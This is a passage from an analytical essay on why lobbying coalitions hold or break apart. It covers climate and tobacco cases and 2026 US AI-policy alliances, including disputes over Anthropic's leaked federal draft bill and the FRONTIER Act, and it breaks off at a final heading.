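The two oil companies blamed the bill's details for their departure. As Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) explains, they thought Congress had departed from USCAP's plan on transport fuels, while supporters of coal had won one concession after another. ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the proposals put American refineries at a disadvantage to foreign ones and ignored natural gas, of which it was one of the country's largest producers. In AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010), BP's spokesman predicted that the help for coal would keep demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years. Before leaving, the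 oil companies had circulated a plan within USCAP in November 2009 to shift costs from refiners to drivers through a fee on fuel, but the group apparently never accepted it.

If the companies were right about the bill, *G* had fallen for them and may have become negative. If *G* is negative, a member's influence is a reason to leave. For example, if the law would cost a company 20 and its membership raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, staying costs it an expected 2, plus dues.

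Climate legislation had also become less likely to pass. In January 2010 the Republicans won a Senate seat in Massachusetts that gave them enough votes to block it. The House bill's treatment of refineries had been public since the previous summer, so the timing of the companies' exit fits the worsening odds better than it fits their stated complaint. But they left by not renewing their memberships, and the date may have been when the next payment was due.

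The dues can't have mattered much. They were $100,000 a year, and ConocoPhillips, with revenue of $149 billion in 2009, took in that much about every 21 seconds. Having to stand behind a joint position was the larger burden. *Oil majors go solo with emissions campaign* quotes a BP spokesman saying that the legislative effort was becoming "more focused on specific details". Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, ConocoPhillips drop out of Climate Action Program* (2010) reports that both companies thought they would be more effective alone.

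The departures are hard to explain simply because Shell, also an oil company, faced the same Senate and the same bill but stayed. Three companies had also joined the coalition during the previous year. Shell may have cared more about influencing the next draft, or it may have expected worse publicity if it left.

BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which was campaigning against the kind of law that USCAP wanted. Skocpol argues that companies could therefore back both sides, while the environmental groups had to honour every compromise or see the alliance collapse. The groups made more and more concessions on free permits and on offsets, which let polluters pay for cuts elsewhere. Commitment makes a member loyal but also easy to exploit, because allies who know how much it would lose by leaving can demand concessions that hurt it almost as much.

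The Senate's leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010. The companies' departures probably did not kill it, because it was already in serious trouble when they left. No Republican senator was willing to support a version of it, and several Democrats from coal and oil states were doubtful. Skocpol blames USCAP's strategy of bargaining among insiders without a popular movement behind it. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* rejects her view that the partnership was the main problem.

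### Leaving without changing sides

Electric utilities, railways, manufacturers, and oil and coal producers formed the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) in 1989. It became a chief opponent of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. Its members gave more than $63 million to American candidates and parties, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*. Unlike USCAP, the GCC had no environmental groups to satisfy, which should have made it easier to hold together.

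The Global Climate Coalition held together for several years, but Shell and BP had left by the end of 1998. Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out* lists five more large members that left between early December 1999 and mid-March 2000: Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the electric utility Southern Company and General Motors. The coalition then had no carmakers and only two oil producers.

Few of the companies that left had changed their minds about the treaty. Texaco restated its opposition to Kyoto as it left, and Ford and DaimlerChrysler said that leaving did not mean they supported binding limits, according to edie, an environmental news service. Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member* reports that Texaco denied any fundamental difference with the GCC and said it wanted to speak for itself.

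If these companies still opposed Kyoto, they presumably wanted to defeat it almost as much as before, but belonging to the GCC had become worse for their image. The GCC was known for attacking climate science as well as the treaty, and by 2000 many large companies were advertising their own plans to reduce the use of fossil fuels. A carmaker could not easily look modern while paying for such attacks. It could also leave and still benefit if the treaty was defeated, because other companies would go on opposing it.

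Departures like these can lead to others, because critics then focus on the remaining members. Suppose public criticism does 40 units of harm to a coalition, shared equally among its ten members, and each member expects to gain 5 units by staying. Each suffers 4 units of harm, so all ten stay. If three leave for reasons of their own, the other seven share the same 40 units, about 5.7 each, and should all leave too, even though neither the treaty nor their businesses have changed. Five exits in under four months seem to fit this pattern, but the companies may also have been reacting separately to the same public mood.

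The GCC disbanded in 2002, according to DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*. By then it had less to lobby for, because President George W. Bush opposed Kyoto. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The politics of energy*, he dropped a campaign promise on carbon dioxide within two months of taking office, after intense lobbying by coal producers and users. The American Petroleum Institute and the National Association of Manufacturers, both former GCC members, kept lobbying against emission limits after it disbanded.

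It had lasted 13 years, long enough to satisfy the ACF's stability hypothesis. Commercial interests can evidently hold an alliance for that long when the stakes stay put. (An ACF scholar could reply that the members also shared a belief, namely that limits on emissions would wreck the economy.)

### Philip Morris and the health campaigners

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids agreed on very little except a bill to let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. The FDA had claimed this power in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never granted it (Redhead and Burrows, 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). According to PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, a hostile account of the company's plans, Philip Morris then asked the Campaign to help it work out what sort of regulation to support.

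The alliance nearly failed at the start. In October 2003 Philip Morris announced that talks over the bill had broken down because the other side insisted on letting the FDA ban cigarettes. Matthew Myers, the Campaign's president, called this completely false in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry* (2003). But within a year Philip Morris and the Campaign were supporting the same bill. The House rejected it in 2004, sponsors reintroduced it in 2005 and 2007, and Congress passed it on 12 June 2009.

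Philip Morris had plenty to gain from the bill. Its competitors opposed it, complaining that it would strengthen the market leader's position, according to Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks*. Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win smokers from a famous one. *Thank You for Regulating* (2009), a law review article, quotes a tobacco expert's suggestion that Congress rename the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act". The company also wanted a better image. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that the company's own market research had found that 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe. Philip Morris may also have supported the bill partly because it expected stricter rules or more lawsuits otherwise.

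The company's membership also made a large difference to the bill's prospects. Joel Nitzkin, a doctor who criticised the law, said in Democracy Now!'s *Up in Smoke* that its supporters had decided Congress would pass regulation only with Philip Morris's endorsement. He was describing other people's reasoning, and the endorsement was not sufficient, since the bill failed with it in 2004. But if he was right, *d* was high for the company throughout, and neither side could replace the other.

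The main change over those five years was that the bill became likely to pass, as the elections of 2006 and 2008 gave the Democrats both chambers of Congress and then the presidency. Philip Morris was still the market leader, so it still stood to gain from the bill and had no reason to leave the coalition at that point.

Joining the tobacco coalition also required little of either side, because neither had to defend the other. In May 2005, with the bill before Congress, Myers testified in the government's lawsuit against Philip Morris (*Written Direct*, 2005). In December 2008, he celebrated a decision that allowed smokers to sue the company for deceptive marketing (*U.S. Supreme Court Ruling Allowing Light Cigarette Lawsuits Is Victory for Consumers*, 2008). The tobacco allies had to agree on only one bill about one product and could fight about everything else, whereas USCAP's members had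 to reach a consensus on rules for the whole economy.

At least one health campaigner came to trust the company. The chief lobbyist of the American Lung Association was cynical about it at first but later believed that it had really changed its aims, according to *Thank You for Regulating*. The Campaign's later conduct suggests that any trust had limits. A year after the law passed, when the two sides already had what they wanted from each other, Myers (2010), in *FDA Acts to Prevent Philip Morris from Evading New Ban*, supported the regulator against the company in a dispute over "light" cigarettes.

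So a coalition of convenience can survive years of hostility between its members and last long enough to win. But the law may not have been worth having. Nitzkin argued that, apart from new graphic warnings, the law's marketing restrictions either repeated existing ones or were of a kind the Supreme Court had already struck down.

### When like-minded allies split

Coalitions based on shared beliefs can also split. The tobacco bill divided people who agreed that smoking was a disaster and that the industry had lied about it. By the end of May 2008, an African American tobacco prevention network had withdrawn its support. After the bill passed, Stanton Glantz and colleagues argued that past compromises with the industry had helped public health in the short term but hindered long-term progress, and that companies could now improve their image by pointing out that the FDA regulated them.

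The ACF allows for disputes about secondary matters such as the design of a law, but this one put old colleagues on opposite sides of the movement's most important bill in years. One could explain the split by treating their attitude to bargaining with tobacco companies as a policy core belief on which they had never agreed, but that explanation is easy to give after the fact.

The staying condition suggests why conviction can divide people as well as bind them. Strong beliefs magnify the value people place on an outcome, whether that value is positive or negative. A campaigner who thinks a compromise will save lives may value it at 200, where an indifferent lobbyist would value it at 100. Another campaigner, who cares just as much about the same cause but thinks the compromise will rescue the industry's reputation, may value it at −200 and be more determined to leave because of that conviction.

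Like-minded allies stayed together under similar strain during the campaign for American health reform. Skocpol compares USCAP with Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations that formed before the 2008 election. Members of its steering committee had to agree on detailed principles and contribute at least half a million dollars in cash and staff. They badly wanted a public insurance plan to compete with private insurers. When it became clear in early 2010 that Congress would not include one in the bill, they dropped the demand and kept lobbying until the Affordable Care Act passed that March.

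These allies still thought the weaker law was much better than none, while the critics of the tobacco law thought it might be worse than none. That difference probably mattered more than how much each group of allies had in common beforehand, because people who share a goal can still disagree about whether a particular compromise serves it.

Belief does seem to affect what people do after they leave a coalition. Glantz and his colleagues went on opposing the tobacco industry, so the two halves of the movement could work together again on the next measure. BP and ConocoPhillips left USCAP and remained in a trade association that was fighting the climate bill. ConocoPhillips said it still supported mandatory federal limits on emissions, but an investor who had once withdrawn a shareholder resolution in response to its promises answered "No, quite the opposite" when asked whether the company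 had lived up to expectations.

### When unlike partners win

Early studies found that lobbying in a coalition was either unrelated to success or associated with failure, according to a short review in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk 2024). Later studies found that success was related to who was in the coalition.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. On issues that attracted many lobbyists, coalitions that united different kinds of interests, such as business associations and campaign groups, got what they wanted more often than uniform ones, but they did worse on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many people are watching, so they value evidence of broad support more. Members also have more reason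 to overcome their differences when they face strong competition. When few lobbyists are involved, a diverse coalition still has to hold meetings and make compromises but gains little from them.

If this holds in the United States, a developer and a safety group could help each other considerably on a frontier AI bill that is in the news every week, but they might do better to lobby separately on an obscure amendment.

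Geoff Lorenz reports a similar advantage in Congress in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He studied organisations' public positions on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and found that committees were more likely to take up a bill if its supporters came from many different industries and causes. Large coalitions did slightly worse than small ones, other things being equal, and supporters' campaign contributions made no detectable difference. Variety helped most when no single party controlled both chambers and the presidency, perhaps because committee chairs then needed more evidence that a bill could survive.

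Public positions don't show private support, such as that of Amazon's cloud unit for the GAIN AI Act. It is also possible that a sensible bill attracts many kinds of supporters but would have advanced without them. And a bill that clears a committee is still far from becoming law. The climate bill that USCAP's members supported passed the House but failed in the Senate.

The kind of variety in a coalition also affects its influence. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines joint comments on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included different types of organisation, but not from those that were merely bipartisan or dominated by business. A developer that recruits five other technology companies and one small charity may therefore gain less than it hopes.

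Groups with little money have the most reason to seek partners unlike themselves. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Robin Phinney studies the years before the 1996 American welfare reform and argues that advocates for the poor made up for their lack of resources by forming such alliances. These alliances are hard to hold together, which is part of their value, because legislators can infer from the effort that the members care about the measure.

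Dodyk offers a less flattering explanation. In his mathematical model, two groups want to change a policy but disagree about how, and each joins a coalition only if it expects to do at least as well as it would alone. If they compete, each must show the policymaker all its evidence or lose to the other, but if they join forces, they can agree to withhold unfavourable evidence. Under some conditions, a more diverse pair is then more likely to succeed, but the resulting policy is worse on average.

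Nobody has tested this directly, but it is a reason for caution about joint endorsements. If a safety group and an AI developer negotiated a bill's text together, each may have agreed not to mention flaws it knows about, while a legislator might assume that the two had checked the bill independently from opposing positions.

### How long they last

Researchers know much less about how long mixed coalitions survive. In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano reviewed 80 articles from 1985 to 2023 and sorted the field into work on why groups join coalitions, on whether coalitions have influence, and on concepts. Ideological affinity and the prominence of an issue were among the main reasons for joining. How long coalitions survive was not one of the field's main questions.

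*Interest Group Coalitions in the States* (Newmark and Nownes 2025), the best recent survey, drew on answers from over 2,000 lobbyists in all 50 American states. It found that most coalitions had ten members or fewer and that groups belonged to both short-term and long-term ones. This does not establish whether mixed coalitions break up sooner than uniform ones, so the common expectation that alliances of convenience are brief rests more on theory than on data.

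The three cases above are not enough to estimate how long a coalition of convenience usually lasts. USCAP lasted three years before its oil companies began to leave, the tobacco alliance lasted about five years until it won, and the GCC lasted 13 years. These cases may also be unrepresentative because they are famous, and alliances tend to become famous by quarrelling in public or by uniting expected opponents.

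The resulting distortion could be large. Suppose 20 of 100 alliances of convenience end in a public quarrel and the other 80 end quietly, many because their members got what they wanted. If journalists and scholars write about half of the quarrels and one in twenty of the quiet endings, they will describe 10 quarrels and 4 quiet endings. A reader would conclude that about 70 percent of such alliances end in a public quarrel, when the true figure is 20 percent.

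Hindsight adds to the problem. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* argues that if the recession had come at another time, or the Senate had not needed 60 votes, the climate bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's strategy. Alliances across party lines may also have become harder to form and easier to break since then. Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, describes American interest groups increasingly lining up behind one party or the other. To find out how long such alliances last, researchers would have to list them when they form, including those that attract little attention, and follow them all until they end.

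## Two AI alliances under strain in 2026

Two American AI alliances are still active, so hindsight cannot yet distort accounts of them. One is Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose main backers are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other is between Anthropic and the safety groups that have supported the same state bills. Both came under strain in 2026, when members did things that their partners or their own employees strongly disliked.

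### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million in backing. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to support friendly candidates from both parties in state and national races and oppose politicians it thought were holding the industry back. It would broadly follow the positions of David Sacks, the White House adviser who later accused Anthropic of regulatory capture.

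Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the network $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo. Each gave the same amount to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group hostile to the network, put the total raised at $75 million, which would make the couple's share a third. *Guardrails Alliance Challenges Leading the Future in AI Regulation Politics* (Miller, 2026) puts the total above $100 million, perhaps because that figure includes pledges. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that by mid-July 2026 the network had sent $10 million to each of two affiliated committees and had $31 million left for the midterm elections.

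The two main backers have different commercial interests. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many young companies, while OpenAI is one of the few developers large enough for the frontier AI bills to cover. This hardly mattered in 2025, because both wanted to stop states from writing their own rules, as did Sacks and his allies in Congress. Congressional Republicans tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defence bill. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) recounts that they made this last-minute attempt on 20 November and still had not published the text four days later.

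In 2026 OpenAI, whose president was one of the network's largest donors, began to endorse state bills of the kind the network had set out to prevent.

The network also had trouble in New York, where it targeted Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in the 12th district. Piper (2026) wrote in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that by late June Bores had gained support after the network attacked him, and argued that the cryptocurrency industry's campaign methods do not work for AI.

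Bores might have gained support without the attacks, and one race is not much evidence about a national network. But if the attacks helped him, the backers were paying to make their own goal less likely. In that case, *d* in the staying condition was negative, and a backer should have wanted to stop the attacks however much it valued the goal.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Any federal override of state laws will then need Democratic leaders' consent, so an alliance that took its position from a Republican White House may have to change it. The election result does not show whether the network's money was well spent, since the network supported candidates from both parties.

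### OpenAI keeps its distance

OpenAI said in a statement on 1 June 2026 that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. The pressure for the statement came from inside the company. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees had raised concerns about the network and about some of OpenAI's own policy work. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the network.

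According to Transformer, one of the network's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". That contradicts the statement, but an operative might exaggerate a famous company's involvement to impress people, and OpenAI had reason to play down its role because it had restless employees to reassure. The election records list the gifts under the couple's own names. Still, Brockman's fortune presumably depends on OpenAI, so a personal donation could serve the company's interests even if nobody there asked for it.

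A statement of this kind makes commercial sense because OpenAI loses less by issuing it than by leaving. Suppose the network's work is worth an expected 10 units to OpenAI, and the association does 12 units of damage through resignations and bad publicity. OpenAI should then want Brockman to withdraw. If a statement reduces the damage to 5, OpenAI does better to publish it and let him stay. The statement took no money from Leading the Future.

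Some employees went further and funded the opposition. Axios counts more than $2 million in combined contributions to the safety side from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Miller reports that another rival, the Guardrails Alliance, launched on 18 June with $5 million, mainly from individual tech workers and labour unions, and hoped to raise $15 million. People at OpenAI were therefore financing both sides, so the beliefs attributed to a company may be those of whichever employees run its policy.

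The network has reportedly since come to support SB 315 in Illinois and the RAISE Act. If so, the backers stayed together because the network's position moved towards OpenAI's. Andreessen Horowitz probably gave up little, as both laws put their main duties on large developers and few of the firm's start-ups would have to comply soon. The backers could also keep their original aim, because similar state laws can serve as a draft for a single national standard. An ACF scholar could say that the backers gave up a secondary belief, about which laws to oppose, and kept their core belief that the country should have one set of light rules.

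But the network had other reasons to change its position. Attacking a sponsor of the RAISE Act had apparently gone badly, and supporting a law that has already passed is easy, so a network with a single backer might have made the same change.

### Anthropic's money and its terms

Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and has ties to three super PACs. One of these, Public First PAC, raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, much of it from Anthropic's executives and employees, and transferred $3.3 million to an affiliate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. These figures come from Axios.

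Anthropic's policy positions at the time were close to those of the safety groups. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws Anthropic had supported, and proposed regulating AI models like aircraft. Developers would have to test their models and submit to audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of a model that fell short.

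He published the essay with a legislative proposal, the Advanced AI Framework. Anthropic (2026) asked Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted the override to cover only specific functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks or licensing evaluators. It also proposed that courts resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states, and that complying with the federal rules not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, Trump had been urging Congress to replace state rules, so the framework put Anthropic at odds with the White House again.

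Safety groups were judging federal bills by similar standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, the best federal framework anyone had proposed. But he concluded that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, then developed part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The campaign group ARI responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In September the bill was still in committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and it will expire in January unless this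 Congress passes it.

### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the draft was genuine. Its spokesperson said the text represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Critics soon compared the draft with the framework and the FRONTIER Act.

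| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, and possibly licences, ratings and random assignment | The Commerce Department licenses them and can revoke the licence | They register with the department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | A range of options, including lawsuits and temporary orders | The department orders a suspension, and a court can review it later | The department must persuade a court first |
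| Preemption | Only with a rigorous federal law, and then narrow | Overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks | Similar, but also stops states from suspending models on such grounds |
| Later changes | An agency can update the rules | The department reviews its requirements yearly | Congress has to pass a new law |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed evaluators would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to show that it was independent of the industry and submit a plan explaining its methods and how they would keep up with the technology. It would lose the licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had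 ignored its advice. This rule would give evaluators a reason to be strict, but the bill weakens that reason by protecting them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Anthropic's draft also required regular evaluations, which developers could pay for as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the draft included no standards or licences for evaluators. He quotes Bullock's prediction that auditors would therefore compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The June framework had warned about this problem, which it called evaluator shopping, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

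Both bills would let the government act against a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. They differ on who acts first. If an evaluator found that a model already on sale could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Anthropic's draft would require the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department would then have to make its own detailed case in federal court. According to Hashim, the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

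Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model, with the order taking effect on receipt. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse after 45 days at most unless the Secretary replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed. Before a final order, the developer could challenge the suspension in court only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to up to 10 years in prison.

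In return, the FRONTIER Act would protect developers by barring all federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's admirers tend to overlook its weaknesses. For example, the department could raise but not lower the thresholds that determine which models and developers the bill covers, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power to train could escape the rules.

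The two bills are close on preemption. Both would override the main duties in the laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave states free to protect children. But Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of Anthropic's allies on the state bills, concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

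### The criticism and Anthropic's defence

Calvin said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that under it, judges would consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it on the market. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that can change over time. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Hashim found this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thought AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year.

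Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. These provisions would have imposed real duties on Anthropic too.

Within days Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied at length. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints much of his statement, with objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino explained that congressional offices had asked to see the June framework as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the preemption language to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a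 bill that put no limits on either state or federal regulation.

But he defended the court procedure. Anthropic wanted judges to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with dangers in workplaces and chemical plants, but he thought the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse. He thought the bar for using it should be meaningful, but not so high that nobody ever reached it. He replied that the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion came from California law, but agreed it was probably time to revisit it.

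Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI commentator, thought the comparison with workplace safety was wrong because a judge can weigh the ordinary harm of a factory accident against the benefits of keeping the factory open, while a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even in workplace cases, officials can get a temporary restraining order without notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it.

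A rough calculation shows that whether a wrongful suspension or a court delay costs more depends on the size of the possible disaster. If a model earns $20 million a day, wrongly suspending it for the full 45 days costs its developer $900 million. Now suppose that another model has a 1 percent chance each day of causing a disaster, and that a court takes 10 days to block it. The chance of a disaster during the delay is nearly 10 percent. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the bill's threshold, the expected loss from the delay is just under $100 million, much less than the cost of the wrongful suspension. If it would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is almost $10 billion.

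If wrongful and justified suspensions are equally common, someone thinking of the smaller disaster should therefore prefer to go to court first, and someone thinking of the larger one should prefer to suspend first, even if they agree on all the probabilities. But Anthropic has warned about the larger kind of disaster for years, so its critics had reason to be surprised by its choice.

### Three readings of the leak

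Hashim thought the draft showed Anthropic putting its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. The best evidence for this is that the draft omitted the framework's evaluator standards, its licences and an agency's power to update the rules, all of which would have constrained Anthropic. By the framework's own test, a federal law this weak did not justify overriding the states.

The leak also makes Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal less impressive, because the federal draft would probably have overridden it. A company can support an expensive state law quite cheaply if it is asking Congress to replace it with something milder. (Anthropic had said openly in June that it could accept a federal override of state rules on evaluators, though only in exchange for a strong federal law.)

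Yet a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would probably have wanted stricter evaluator rules than the draft contains. A developer that thinks it is safer than its competitors should want demanding evaluators, because it would pass and they might not. If commercial interest explains the weak rules, the aim was to keep costs and delays low for everyone, including OpenAI.

Another reading is that Anthropic and its critics sincerely disagree about how much power the government should have. Anthropic had its own reasons to worry about that power. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Mowshowitz describes the government's treatment of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, as an improvised block that damaged relations with American allies. Even Hashim thought the draft clearly came from a company trying to protect itself after a capricious executive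 branch had targeted it. More importantly, the June framework had already listed court enforcement and limits on officials' discretion as safeguards against overreach, so Anthropic's concern about government power predated the leak.

This reading explains the court procedure well but not the evaluator rules, because someone who distrusts the Commerce Department has even more need of evaluators a judge can trust. It also does not easily explain why the draft would have restricted state courts, which do not answer to the president.

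The concern about abuse of power is also hard to separate from commercial interest, because a suspension ordered out of spite would cost Anthropic a great deal of money. Mowshowitz takes the risk of abuse seriously and still thinks the company put its business first. A better sign of a principled disagreement would be a proposal that limited officials without weakening protection against dangerous models. The framework included such a proposal, under which an agency could act at once in an emergency, but the remedy would be reversed after a set period if a court did not uphold it. The draft relied on a fast lawsuit instead.

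Poor drafting is the most innocent explanation, and some details support it. Cimino said that Anthropic wanted the department to be able to go to court "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment", but according to Hashim, the text required officials to make a separate case. Cimino also said that ambiguous language should favour the states, while Calvin read the draft as taking powers away from them. A mistake is plausible because the draft conflicted with Anthropic's published policy and the company promptly offered to correct it.

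But the evaluator rules, the limits on state courts and the ban on updating the rules all helped developers. If these were independent mistakes, each equally likely to help or hurt developers, the chance that all three would help them is one in eight. That is some evidence that they weren't mistakes, though the three may not have been independent, since a lawyer told to keep the bill short might have left out several powers at once. The company's first response also makes a mistake less likely. Before the criticism grew, its spokesperson called the proposals sensible policies that Congress should act on.

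Different clauses fit different explanations. The court procedure seems to reflect a real disagreement about power, since Anthropic had published the idea months earlier and defended it under pressure. The clause on state courts looks more like bad drafting or an excessive opening bid, because it went further than anything in the framework and Cimino gave it up quickly. Commercial interest best explains the weak rules for evaluators, because the company knew about the danger of evaluator shopping and had already thought of remedies. The staff who wrote the framework and the staff who wrote the bill may simply have had different priorities.

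The revised text should help to distinguish these explanations. If the problem was drafting, Anthropic would probably restore both the evaluator standards and the states' powers. If it was a disagreement about government, the company would probably restore the standards but keep the court procedure. Changing only the most criticised clauses would support the commercial explanation.

### Amodei goes further than the draft

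Amodei has since proposed considerably stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) gives five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the general pace of progress. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow these principles voluntarily. According to Parekh, the company already runs a 14-day version of the speed limit. Parekh describes the direction of the federal rules as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", which would let states add stricter rules, as most safety groups want.

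These proposals are some evidence of belief. A speed limit that only one developer observes slows that developer but not its competitors, so it cannot be a way of raising their costs. In an essay published before the leak, Amodei had already called for embedded evaluators and for governments and industry to control the pace of AI, so Anthropic did not adopt these ideas merely to calm its critics. Cimino had explained in October that some of them were too new for the company to have put into legislative language.

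But an essay commits a company to less than a bill does. The June framework was also stricter than the text Anthropic later showed to Congress. Amodei's principles would be much stronger evidence if they appeared in the company's next draft, with licensed evaluators and a workable way to stop a model.

Amodei's theory of how Anthropic influences the industry makes the company's motives harder to separate. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company attracts good recruits and its competitors copy its practices to avoid losing people. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. On this account, a reputation for safety both helps spread safe practices and is a commercial asset. He also claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

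### A Senate bill on hold

Anthropic's disagreements with legislators may have delayed another bill. In September 2026 the senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. LaCasse, writing for the privacy association IAPP, relays a report that a large part of their motivation was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. In late October the financial news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the three had been close to an agreement, but that disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold.

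The report does not establish that Anthropic was blocking a safety law to protect itself. It rests on unnamed sources, who may have wanted to blame a company for a disagreement among senators, and it leaves open which clause caused the trouble. If Anthropic objected to the proposed federal power to block unsafe models, the safety groups would have had another reason to be angry, but if it objected to weak federal rules that would override the states, those groups shared its position.

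Either way, if the report is right, three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were unwilling to go ahead with the bill without Anthropic's agreement. The company's support would have made a large difference to the bill, much as Philip Morris's did to tobacco regulation. This would also explain why safety groups might want to keep working with Anthropic even though it had just made them furious.

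### Criticising without leaving

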